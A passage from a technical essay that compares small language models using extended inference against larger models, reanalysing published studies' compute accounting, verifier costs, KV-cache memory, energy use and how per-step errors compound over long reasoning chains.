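The allowance therefore depends on how much people will use the model, so even for one pair of models there is no fixed rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. A laboratory that needs a few thousand answers can let the small model write hundreds of times as much on each question. A company that serves millions of customers spreads the training saving over so many answers that x falls almost to 14, the saving from inference alone.

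### Easy and hard questions

Experiments can test whether x times as many tokens make up for the missing parameters. Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They then gave the model extra computation, either to revise its own answers or to search for a solution using a verifier that scored each step. They compared it with a larger model that answered each problem once, always choosing the most probable next token.

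With light use, the small model could generate about 258 times as many tokens as the large one, and extra inference generally beat extra parameters on easy and medium problems and sometimes on the fourth difficulty group. With heavy use, the small model could generate only 16 times as many, and extra inference still did better on easy problems but worse on hard ones. On the hardest group, no method of using the extra tokens made much progress.

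The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains much of this pattern. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in ten thousand attempts on average, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it in 258 attempts. Revision and search can do better than independent attempts, but they also need the model to get something right fairly often.

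Several choices in the experiment favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, and they left the 2,048 attempts this took out of the small model's compute. They measured the compute used for search by the number of answers the model sampled, which leaves out the verifier's computation. The larger model also got only one attempt, although voting over a few attempts might have raised its score. However, PaLM 2 had no training in long reasoning, and the researchers expected better ways of using inference to follow. The result on hard problems therefore applies to the methods of 2024 and may not be a permanent limit.

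### Recognising a correct answer

The idea of trading training compute for inference compute predates these language models. As Snell and colleagues recount, Andy Jones studied this tradeoff in 2021 using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. His programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI surveyed the tradeoff across several domains in 2023, but much of their analysis of language models assumed that the correct answer was already known.

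That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts is correct is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

so pass@60 is about 95%. But on average those 60 attempts contain three correct answers and 57 wrong ones. Someone who picks an attempt at random is still right only 5% of the time, and has paid for 60 attempts instead of one.

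A verifier helps, but it must be very accurate when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose 3 of 60 attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On average it will accept about 2.7 correct attempts and 5.7 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right about 32% of the time. With 600 attempts and the same share correct, pass@k is practically 100%, but the random choice is no more likely to be right. To raise that figure to 90% while still accepting 90% of correct answers, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 190.

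Software tests and formal proof checkers can be that reliable, so repeated sampling works well where they exist. Most mathematics problems have no such check until someone knows the answer. A learned verifier can also get worse results when it has more candidates, because a larger search is more likely to find text that the verifier overrates. Snell and colleagues saw this on easy problems, where one kind of step-by-step search lost accuracy as they increased its budget. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

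The same caution applies to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, which examines how developers should train a model they know they will sample from many times. Snell and colleagues kept the training data fixed, while this study also varied the amount of data. It set separate budgets for training and inference, then looked for the model size, training length and number of attempts that gave the best result within both. For example, an inference budget equal to one forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model allows 100 attempts by a 700-million-parameter model.

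The researchers used results from 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters to predict that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which beat the conventional choices both before and after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a small model can make better use of a fixed training budget than the standard rule suggests. But the tasks were simple enough for models below a billion parameters, and the researchers scored the models by pass@k, which in effect measures performance with a perfect verifier.

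### Small models lead, then saturate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, matched only inference compute, so their comparison doesn't depend on how much people use the model. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and had each model solve GSM8K problems many times. They chose each answer by a vote that weighted every attempt by its score from a verifier. At low budgets, small models made fewer errors because they could make more attempts with the same compute. As the budget grew, their error rates levelled off and larger models overtook them.

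As votes are added, the accuracy of a majority vote levels off at the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. With enough votes, the wrong answer is almost certain to win, even though pass@k approaches 100%. If no wrong answer reached 30%, the right answer would win. Wu and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast. By their bound, the number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two most common answers, and halving the gap quadruples the votes. Accuracy also levels off when votes are weighted by a verifier's scores, but a good verifier raises the limit. With the 30% and 40% split, the right answer would win if its attempts scored on average more than a third higher than those with the common wrong answer.

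From the Pythia results, Wu and colleagues fitted a relation between C, the inference compute per question, and N, the best number of parameters for that budget:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

For a model with 3 billion parameters, log₁₀ N is 9.48, so log₁₀ C is 13.3 and C is about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. That is enough compute for about 3,400 tokens, or roughly 20 GSM8K solutions. The best model size would be below 3 billion parameters with less compute and above it with more.

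The slope of 1.19 means that if the compute budget grows tenfold, the best model becomes about 6.9 times larger and writes only about 1.45 times as many tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens uses 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. For that budget, the relation predicts that the best model has about 13 billion parameters and writes 4,500 tokens.

This doesn't mean that today's small reasoning models write too much. Wu and colleagues limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, so extra tokens could only add more votes, and on easy problems about 20 votes provide most of the benefit of voting. In a long chain of thought, later tokens build on earlier ones, so we have no reason to expect the benefit of extra tokens to level off at the same point.

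They also compared two sizes of Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, and concluded that the 7-billion-parameter version needed about half as much computation as the 34-billion-parameter version to reach similar accuracy. However, the verifier also had 34 billion parameters. Their figures appear to leave out its computation, because they give exactly the same total for 32 attempts with a weighted vote as for 32 attempts with a plain vote, which needs no verifier. The last column of the table adds the verifier's computation, assuming that it reads each token once.

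| Model and number of attempts | Method | MATH-500 | Reported FLOP per question (trillions) | With the verifier (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 32 | Plain vote | 41.0 | 125 | 125 |
| 34B, 8 | Plain vote | 39.9 | 152 | 152 |
| 7B, 32 | Weighted vote | 43.5 | 125 | 730 |
| 34B, 8 | Weighted vote | 41.0 | 152 | 300 |
| 7B, 256 | Weighted vote | 45.5 | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| 34B, 64 | Weighted vote | 46.7 | 1,210 | 2,400 |
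| 7B, 32 | Tree search | 46.8 | 148 | 870 |
| 34B, 32 | Tree search | 49.2 | 708 | 1,400 |

The correction multiplies the small model's compute by nearly six but only doubles the large model's. With a weighted vote, the small model therefore goes from using half as much compute as the large model to using about one and a half times as much. The plain vote avoids this problem, and the small model keeps a slight lead under it on MATH-500. On the easier GSM8K, with compute budgets in about the same proportion, the large model scored 84.3% with a plain vote and the small model scored 80.0%.

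The tree search in the last two rows is Wu and colleagues' own method, REBASE. It builds solutions one step at a time and gives more continuations to the partial solutions that the verifier scores highly. For example, if it divides 16 continuations between two partial solutions that score 0.8 and 0.7, the better one gets 12. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with 32 solutions from REBASE than with a weighted vote over 256 separate solutions, so how the extra tokens are used can matter more than how many there are.

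### A 3-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, February 2025), which compared small models that searched for solutions with much larger models that answered once. Verifiers scored either whole answers or each step, and the researchers chose the best method for each model and level of difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 75.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on the 2024 AIME. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is 135 times larger, scored 71.4% and 23.3%. The AIME difference is two problems, so most of the evidence comes from MATH-500.

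| | Pretraining FLOP | Inference FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3B with search | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ |
| 405B, one answer | 3.65 × 10²⁵ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ |

On these figures, the small model wrote nearly 100 times as many tokens and still used 28% less inference compute. Its total compute was about 225 times lower, but almost all of that difference comes from pretraining, because Liu and colleagues counted all the pretraining compute toward one run of the tests. The pretraining saving would matter much less if it were spread over years of use.

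The inference comparison again depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, but they don't say which one they used for the 3-billion-parameter model's scores or mention the verifier in their account of the computation. If their figure of 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers all 530 questions in the two tests, it corresponds to about 97,000 tokens per question, or about 256 answers of 380 tokens each. The small model alone could plausibly have generated that much text, so the figure probably leaves out the verifier's compute.

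If a verifier reads each of those tokens once, even the smallest verifier tested would raise the small model's inference compute to 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly above the large model's. A 7-billion-parameter verifier would raise it to 2.4 times the large model's, and a 72-billion-parameter verifier to 18 times. A large verifier also undermines the claim about size, because if a 3-billion-parameter model needs a 72-billion-parameter verifier, its results don't show that 3 billion parameters are enough.

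Liu and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 88.0%, while the 72-billion-parameter one raised it to 91.0%. The smaller verifier was therefore enough for most of the improvement. A good verifier was still needed, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored only 58.4% with a plain majority vote, well below the 405-billion-parameter model.

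The large Llama model was also a fairly weak baseline for its size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat it on MATH-500 by 76.8% to 71.4%, with a single attempt and no search. Differences in training between model families can therefore account for a gap of this size without any extra inference. The comparison shows that a small model's rarely used abilities can be very valuable when something can pick out its good answers, but it doesn't establish that 100 times the tokens can generally substitute for 135 times the parameters.

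Search also helped less as models grew. It raised the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.6% to 76.4% and the 72-billion-parameter one from 83.8% to 91.8%. The larger model had less room to improve, however, and the difference is much smaller when measured by the share of errors removed, which was 65% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one.

### Models trained to reason at length

Snell and colleagues and Wu and colleagues published their experiments in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The models they tested wrote short solutions, and extra inference compute mostly went into generating more of them. Small models today put most of their extra tokens into a single chain of thought, so the exchange rates from those experiments are dated. No study seems to have repeated the full comparison, including pretraining, on models trained to reason at length, so the evidence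 on whether the rates have changed is indirect.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that long reasoning has at least widened the range of problems on which a small model can compete. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, even with search and the 72-billion-parameter verifier. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 63.3% with one attempt and no verifier. On MATH-500 their scores were close, at 91.0% and 92.4% respectively. The extra training helped most on harder problems, where Snell and colleagues had found extra inference least effective.

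The experiment by Boizard and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many extra tokens can make up for fewer parameters without a verifier. On open-ended mathematics, their 3-billion-parameter model with long answers slightly outscored their 14-billion-parameter model with short ones. On open-ended tasks, the long-reasoning models wrote about seven times as much as larger short-answer models that took the same compute to train. If that ratio holds for this pair, the small model made up for having 4.7 times fewer parameters by writing seven times as many tokens, and so used about 1.5 times as much inference compute. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, long reasoning was less efficient even in training compute, since a 7-billion-parameter model with short answers needed only a fifth as much as a 3-billion-parameter model with long ones to reach similar accuracy.

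In both of these comparisons, the small model reasons at length and the large one doesn't. When the large model reasons too, the small one has a larger gap to close. Liu and colleagues compared the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, with search, against R1 itself and found them about equal. The small model scored higher on the AIME, 83.3% to 79.8%, and lower on MATH-500, 95.2% to 97.3%. They reported that it used a fifth of R1's inference compute, but they evidently counted all of R1's parameters, because their figure for its pretraining equals 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters on each token. Counting only those, the small model used 3.7 times as much inference compute as R1, and its verifier would add more.

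The next table collects these estimates. The scores within each pair are close but not identical. For R1, the first column counts only active parameters.

| Small model against large model | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of tokens written | Small model's inference compute as a multiple of the large model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B and 34B, plain vote (Wu and colleagues) | 4.9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Llemma 7B and 34B, weighted vote (Wu and colleagues) | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5, or 1.5 with the verifier |
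| Llama 3B with search and 405B (Liu and colleagues) | 135 | 98 | 0.7, or 1.1 to 18 with a verifier |
| Qwen2.5 3B with long answers and 14B with short ones (Boizard and colleagues) | 4.7 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Distilled 7B with search and R1 (Liu and colleagues) | 5.3 | 19 | 3.7, more with a verifier |

When the verifier's compute is included, the small model usually uses at least as much compute per question as the large one. Reasoning training has not obviously improved the rate, and the rate looks worst for the small model in the one pair where both models reason at length. Five rows from three studies are too few to settle the matter, particularly as the small model's compute in the last row includes a search that it may not have needed. But they suggest that a small model reduces compute mainly in training, which matters most when people use the model lightly.

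Small models did better in a broader survey. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models on mathematics and science questions, with one answer per question and length limited only by each model's own maximum. They report that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, by reasoning at length, often matched models of 30 billion or more while using less compute. Further computation added little beyond a certain point, which came later on harder tests.

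This probably reflects training more than size. The largest ordinary model in their results, which has 27 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, scored 26.7% on the 2025 AIME, against 76.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is a closer comparison for the 4-billion-parameter model. It is a mixture-of-experts model from the same release that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token, so the two need similar computation per token. The larger model scored higher on every test, with 83.3% against 76.7% on the AIME, 73.3% against 56.7% on HMMT and 71.7% against 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Unless it wrote much longer answers, its extra parameters improved its reasoning at about the same compute. They do take up memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

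Prucs and colleagues also included attention in their estimates, which could mostly be left out of earlier comparisons. In the models they examined, attention took about 12% of the computation at 4,000 tokens, 35% at 16,000 and more than half at 32,000. A chain of thought ten times longer can therefore require much more than ten times the computation, so the simple factor x overstates how far a small model can extend a single chain.

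*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and finds that the best result for a given type of model keeps rising with the budget. This seems to contradict the finding that performance levels off, but the paper picks the best method at each budget, whereas Prucs and colleagues looked at single answers. Performance can also keep rising steadily while the gains get smaller.

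*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is the most direct recent comparison of small and large models from the same family. Groups of 8-billion-parameter models never reached the 64.3% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with a single chain of thought, although the largest groups used more computation than the large model did. The researchers stored both models at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt the smaller one more. They also cite earlier work in which small models with majority voting beat much larger ones, and suggest that the outcome depends on how strong the models are to begin with.

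A full count of a distilled model's total compute should also include its teacher's. Liu and colleagues put the pretraining compute of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model at 7.56 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure covers the Qwen model it started from but leaves out R1, whose chains of thought it was trained to imitate. Leaving out R1 is reasonable for a developer who can download its outputs for free. But the compute needed to create the ability in the first place includes R1's, so by that measure the small model's total is larger than R1's.

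## Measurements of what long reasoning costs on hardware

Most of the comparisons so far have counted 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. That leaves out attention and the time a chip spends reading the model's record of earlier tokens from memory. Current chips read from memory much more slowly than they calculate. Both omissions matter most for a small model that makes up for its size by generating many tokens.

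### The cost of a 50,000-token answer

Each layer of a standard model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the key of each earlier token to measure how relevant that earlier token is, then adds up the values, weighted by relevance. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

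Several "heads" in each layer do this side by side. According to Raschka, each of VibeThinker-3B's 36 layers has 16 heads that make the comparisons and 2 that supply the keys and values. Each head works with 128 numbers, a sixteenth of the model's width of 2,048. For each earlier token, a layer does 16 × 128 multiplications and as many additions to compare keys, and the same again to add up values. Over the whole model this comes to

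36 × 16 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 294,912 FLOP

or about 3 × 10⁵ for each token of context. The parameters take about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token whatever the context, so attention overtakes them at about 20,000 tokens. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives half as much for attention. That is right as an average over a whole text, because a token has on average half of the text before it.

An answer of L tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × L + 1.5 × 10⁵ × L² FLOP. The cache grows by 36,864 bytes per token, because each of the 36 layers stores a key and a value for each of 2 heads, with 128 numbers each at two bytes per number. The table applies these formulas to three answer lengths.

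| Length of answer | FLOP for parameters | FLOP for attention | Total FLOP | Cache at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,556 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 GB |
| 50,000 tokens | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 14.7 × 10¹⁴ | 20.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 GB |

These figures are calculations. The middle length is an assumption that fits within the 64,000-token window Xu and colleagues used in training, because they don't report how many tokens VibeThinker-3B generates. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports the shortest length, a measured average for a different model, Qwen3-8B, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT. For AMOBench, a set of problems harder than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Xu and colleagues recommend a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. A typical AIME answer may therefore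 take much less than 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a very hard problem up to three times that.

### One user or many

At two bytes per parameter, VibeThinker-3B's weights (its parameters as the chip stores them) take up 6 GB. When the model serves one user, the chip reads all the weights and the whole cache for every token. For a 50,000-token answer, it reads 300 terabytes of weights and 46 terabytes of cache. Suppose the chip can do 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, which is close to the ratio for NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips. The reading then takes as long as 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 150 times the computation needed for the answer, so the chip's arithmetic units sit idle most of the time.

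Companies with many users reduce the weight reading per answer by processing a batch of answers together. The chip reads each weight matrix once and multiplies it by the current token of every user. With 100 users, each answer's share of the weight reading falls from 300 terabytes to 3. Batching doesn't reduce the 46 terabytes of cache reading per answer, because each cache holds a different text. With seven or more users, this exceeds each answer's share of the weight reading. Separate attempts at the same question can share the cache of the prompt, but in long reasoning the prompt is a small part of the text.

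*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy batching saves on an NVIDIA A100 chip. In batches of up to eight, energy per token fell by as much as 87%, close to the 87.5% saving expected if a batch of eight used no more energy than a single request. But the contexts were at most 1,800 tokens long, so there was little cache to read.

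### Kinetics and the case against small models

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, a paper from June 2025, argue that earlier work consistently overestimated small models because it counted only FLOP. Their examples include the experiments of Snell and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. They propose a combined measure, eFLOP, which converts memory reads into the number of operations the chip could have done in the same time. Leaving out the prompt, the cost of one answer is

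eFLOP = 2PL + rDL² + I × DL²

P is the number of parameters and L is the length of the answer. D is the number of values the cache stores per token, r is the number of query heads that share each key-value head, and I is the number of FLOP the chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte. The three terms cover the parameters, the attention computation and reading the cache. The researchers assume large batches, so there is no term for reading the weights.

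With I = 300, the third term for the 50,000-token answer is 1.4 × 10¹⁶, about 20 times the sum of the other two. By this measure, reading the cache accounts for nearly all of the total for long reasoning, and doubling the length of an answer almost quadruples that total.

The researchers applied the measure to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the specifications of NVIDIA's B200 chip. They varied either the maximum length of a single answer or the number of attempts, and found the model with the highest accuracy on the 2024 AIME at each budget. Every model size was best over some range of budgets when the budgets were counted in FLOP. When they were counted in eFLOP, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was best only where accuracy was negligible.

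They conclude that a developer should first put resources into a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then into longer answers or more attempts. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models made good use of chains longer than 10,000 tokens. Following this rule gave the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. The results were similar on the 2025 AIME and on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, but for the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

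Small models do badly on this measure because their caches are large for their size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters enlarges the cache by only 18%. The next table shows the effect, using sizes from *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025). The row for VibeThinker-3B is a calculation.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits (GB) | Cache at 30,000 tokens (GB) | Cache as a share of weights |
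|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.4 | 3.2 | 229% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 | 3.2 | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 4.1 | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0 | 7.3 | 12% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 6 | 1.1 | 18% |

Sadhukhan and colleagues give an example of how this changes the tradeoff between tokens and parameters. Counting only the FLOPs from the parameters, generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as generating 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter one, which is enough for the smaller model to finish most of the tasks. When the cache accounts for most of the hardware use, the same 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only about 9,000 from the smaller model.

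That rate depends heavily on the small model's design. VibeThinker-3B's cache is about a quarter the size of Qwen3-4B's because it has fewer key-value heads. By the same formula, it could write about 17,000 tokens with the hardware resources needed for those 8,000. This is still less than half the number expected from its parameter count, but nearly twice the number for Qwen3-4B.

The threshold also depends on how well developers have trained the small models. VibeThinker-3B scores 91.4 on the 2025 AIME, while Xu and colleagues list 92.3 for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a much larger member of the family that Sadhukhan and colleagues tested. If Sadhukhan and colleagues had included a 3-billion-parameter model this good, the threshold would probably not have been 14 billion. The lasting part of their argument is that an estimate based on FLOP alone understates the hardware resources that long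 answers use on a busy server, and that the error is larger for small models. They say this may not hold on a laptop or a single graphics card, where reading the weights can account for most of the resources used and a smaller model may be the better choice.

### When memory is scarce

A device's memory must also hold the weights and the cache. Kim and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed amount of memory between the two. They tested about 1,700 combinations of model size, numerical precision, answer length and number of attempts on the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, again with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled answer length by cutting answers off at a set limit and inserting the word "Wait" to make a model continue if it was about to stop early.

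When the weights took up less than about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, using extra memory for a larger model raised accuracy more than using it for a longer answer. For instance, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000, although both needed about 2.6 GB in total. The larger model also finished sooner because it wrote a third as many tokens. Above that size, longer answers were the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising.

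The best precision depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, 4 bits per parameter usually gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory, because it left room for more parameters. On the AIME, 8 or 16 bits were better, even though that meant fewer parameters or shorter answers. Low precision seems to damage long calculations more than recall.

Majority voting needs far more memory when the attempts run together. With Qwen3-0.6B, sixteen attempts of 30,000 tokens each need 51 GB of cache, while the model's weights need only 1.4 GB. Kim and colleagues found that voting was worth the memory it used only at or above the same 4.2 GB threshold. VibeThinker-3B's claim-level procedure starts with 32 attempts. If they all ran at once and each reached 50,000 tokens, their caches would fill 59 GB, so a laptop would have to run them a few at a time.

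### Making long answers cheaper

Sadhukhan and colleagues propose sparse attention as a remedy, in which each new token uses only a selected part of the cache. In their practical version, the model divides the cache into blocks and stores an average key for each. It compares the new token with these averages and reads only the blocks that match best. If it reads a fixed number of tokens for each new token, the main part of the work of generating an answer grows in proportion to the answer's length instead of the square of its length.

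At low budgets, this version raised accuracy on the AIME by 45 percentage points, and it matched full attention with up to 8.6 times fewer resources. An idealised version, which finds the most relevant tokens exactly, gained up to 60 points at low budgets and about 5 at high ones. These gains are an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best settings for each problem with hindsight. A simpler method that keeps only the most recent tokens performed much worse, so a long chain of thought must often depend on text the model wrote much earlier.

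Sparse attention benefits small models most. With it, the Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were again the best choice over a wide range of budgets. On servers with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, the practical version increased the smallest model's output about 26-fold, according to an estimate that adds up timings of single layers. The strongest evidence against small models in *Kinetics* therefore applies to standard attention, and the paper shows how developers could remove much of the disadvantage.

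Shared key-value heads are already common. If each of VibeThinker-3B's 16 comparing heads had its own keys and values, the model's cache at 50,000 tokens would be 14.7 GB instead of 1.8 GB. Chkir and colleagues measured the effect on energy as the context grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per token rose by 17% to 18% in two models without shared heads and by 3% to 4% in two models with them. Mistral-7B's sliding window limits attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Chkir and colleagues attribute part of the smaller increase to this window, but it can't have excluded anything from a context of 1,800 tokens. Sharing heads divides the cache by a constant but doesn't change the attention computation, so the total computation still grows with the square of the length.

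Hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers and a substitute that needs less computation and memory in the rest. If 9 of VibeThinker-3B's 36 layers kept full attention and the others needed almost no cache, attention would start to require more computation per token than the parameters at about 80,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Training for shorter answers, as Xu and colleagues do, helps with any architecture. Cutting an answer from 50,000 tokens to 25,000 reduces VibeThinker-3B's computation by a factor of 2.8 and its cache reading by a factor of four.

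### Time and energy in 2026

*Kinetics* calculates hardware use from a formula, but researchers have since timed small models directly. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a new chip, reports timings for seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user on an NVIDIA B300. Each token took about 1.1 milliseconds plus 0.17 milliseconds per gigabyte of weights. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model should take about 2.1 milliseconds per token and an 8-billion-parameter model about 3.8. The smaller model can therefore write only 1.8 times as many tokens in the same time, although the larger one has 2.7 times as many parameters.

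As models shrink towards the size of the genome anchor, their gains in speed fall further behind the reduction in size. A model with 750 million parameters would take about 1.4 milliseconds per token, less than three times as fast as one with 8 billion. Of that time, 1.1 milliseconds is a fixed overhead, which may partly reflect the standard software used in the test and could be reduced by better software. On present systems, though, small models save less than their size suggests, because the overhead remains when serving one user and the caches remain on a busy server.

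The most useful measure of energy is the amount used per solved problem, and by this measure long reasoning can save energy on difficult problems. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B solved 3% of the 2024 AIME problems with a budget of 2,048 tokens and 46% with 11,896. It estimates that the shorter answer used 89 joules, which is about 3,000 joules per solved problem. If energy per token stayed the same, the longer answers would use about 1,100 joules per solved problem. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because the cache grows with the length of the answer.

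The extra tokens are often wasted on easier problems. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) compared models of about 4 billion parameters running locally on three sets of school and college mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote about three times as much as Gemma3-4B and used 0.49 to 0.55 watt-hours per question, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for Gemma3-4B. Accuracy can be calculated by multiplying energy per question by correct answers per watt-hour. On that basis, Qwen3-4B scored about 97% to Gemma3-4B's 95% in probability and statistics and 79% to 68% in eighth-grade mathematics, but trailed by 79% to 86% in calculus. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model offered a better balance of accuracy and energy than a smaller one prompted to reason step by step. Prompting is a weaker method than reasoning training, so that result is weak evidence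 about models like VibeThinker-3B.

One measurement seems to contradict the claim that energy use grows faster than length. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) ran a single model on the AIME with its thinking mode on and off. The model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem with thinking and 5,991 without, yet energy per token differed by less than 0.4%. This would happen if most of the energy went to reading the weights and other work that is the same for every token, as it does when few users share the chip. The graphics processors alone used 17.5 joules per token, while the SIMPLE estimate for Qwen3-1.7B is 0.04 joules. Model size alone can't explain a 400-fold difference, so energy figures from separate studies are unsafe to compare.

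*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, a broader study from October 2026, tested many models. The energy they used per correct AIME answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 watt-hours and had little to do with accuracy. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the problems, gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting used the least energy per correct answer, 1.5 watt-hours, and GLM-4.7 with thinking used the most, 50 watt-hours. Some of that 33-fold difference comes from hardware, because gpt-oss-120b ran on a single workstation card and GLM-4.7 on eight data-centre chips. But gpt-oss-120b is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters on each token, so it gets much of a small model's energy saving.

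## Tests of how far accuracy holds as reasoning gets longer

A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens about one question may take hundreds of steps to reach its answer. Long reasoning can replace parameters only if such a model can complete those steps without a mistake that ruins the result. Benchmark scores provide little direct evidence of whether it can, because they don't separate failures to find a method from mistakes in carrying it out.

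### If every error is final

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never recovers from a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
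|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. A small model can therefore look almost as good as a large one on short questions and still fail much sooner on long ones.

The most direct way to make up for a model's lower accuracy with extra tokens is to have it check and correct its work. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but checks each one, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps. Only about 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a remaining error rises from 37% to 90%. If each check is as long as the step it examines, this tenfold drop in the error rate only doubles the number of tokens. Backtracking applies the same idea to whole approaches,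 since a model that reaches a contradiction can return to an earlier point and try something else.

Successful small models probably rely on checking and correcting their own errors. If VibeThinker-3B's AIME solutions took 400 steps each and it never repaired an error, its score of 94.3% would require an accuracy of 99.985% per step. It seems more likely that the model makes many mistakes and catches most of them. But checking works best on random slips, and a model that has learned a false formula will probably miss the error every time it checks.

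### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no stored knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion, at first without any reasoning before the answer.

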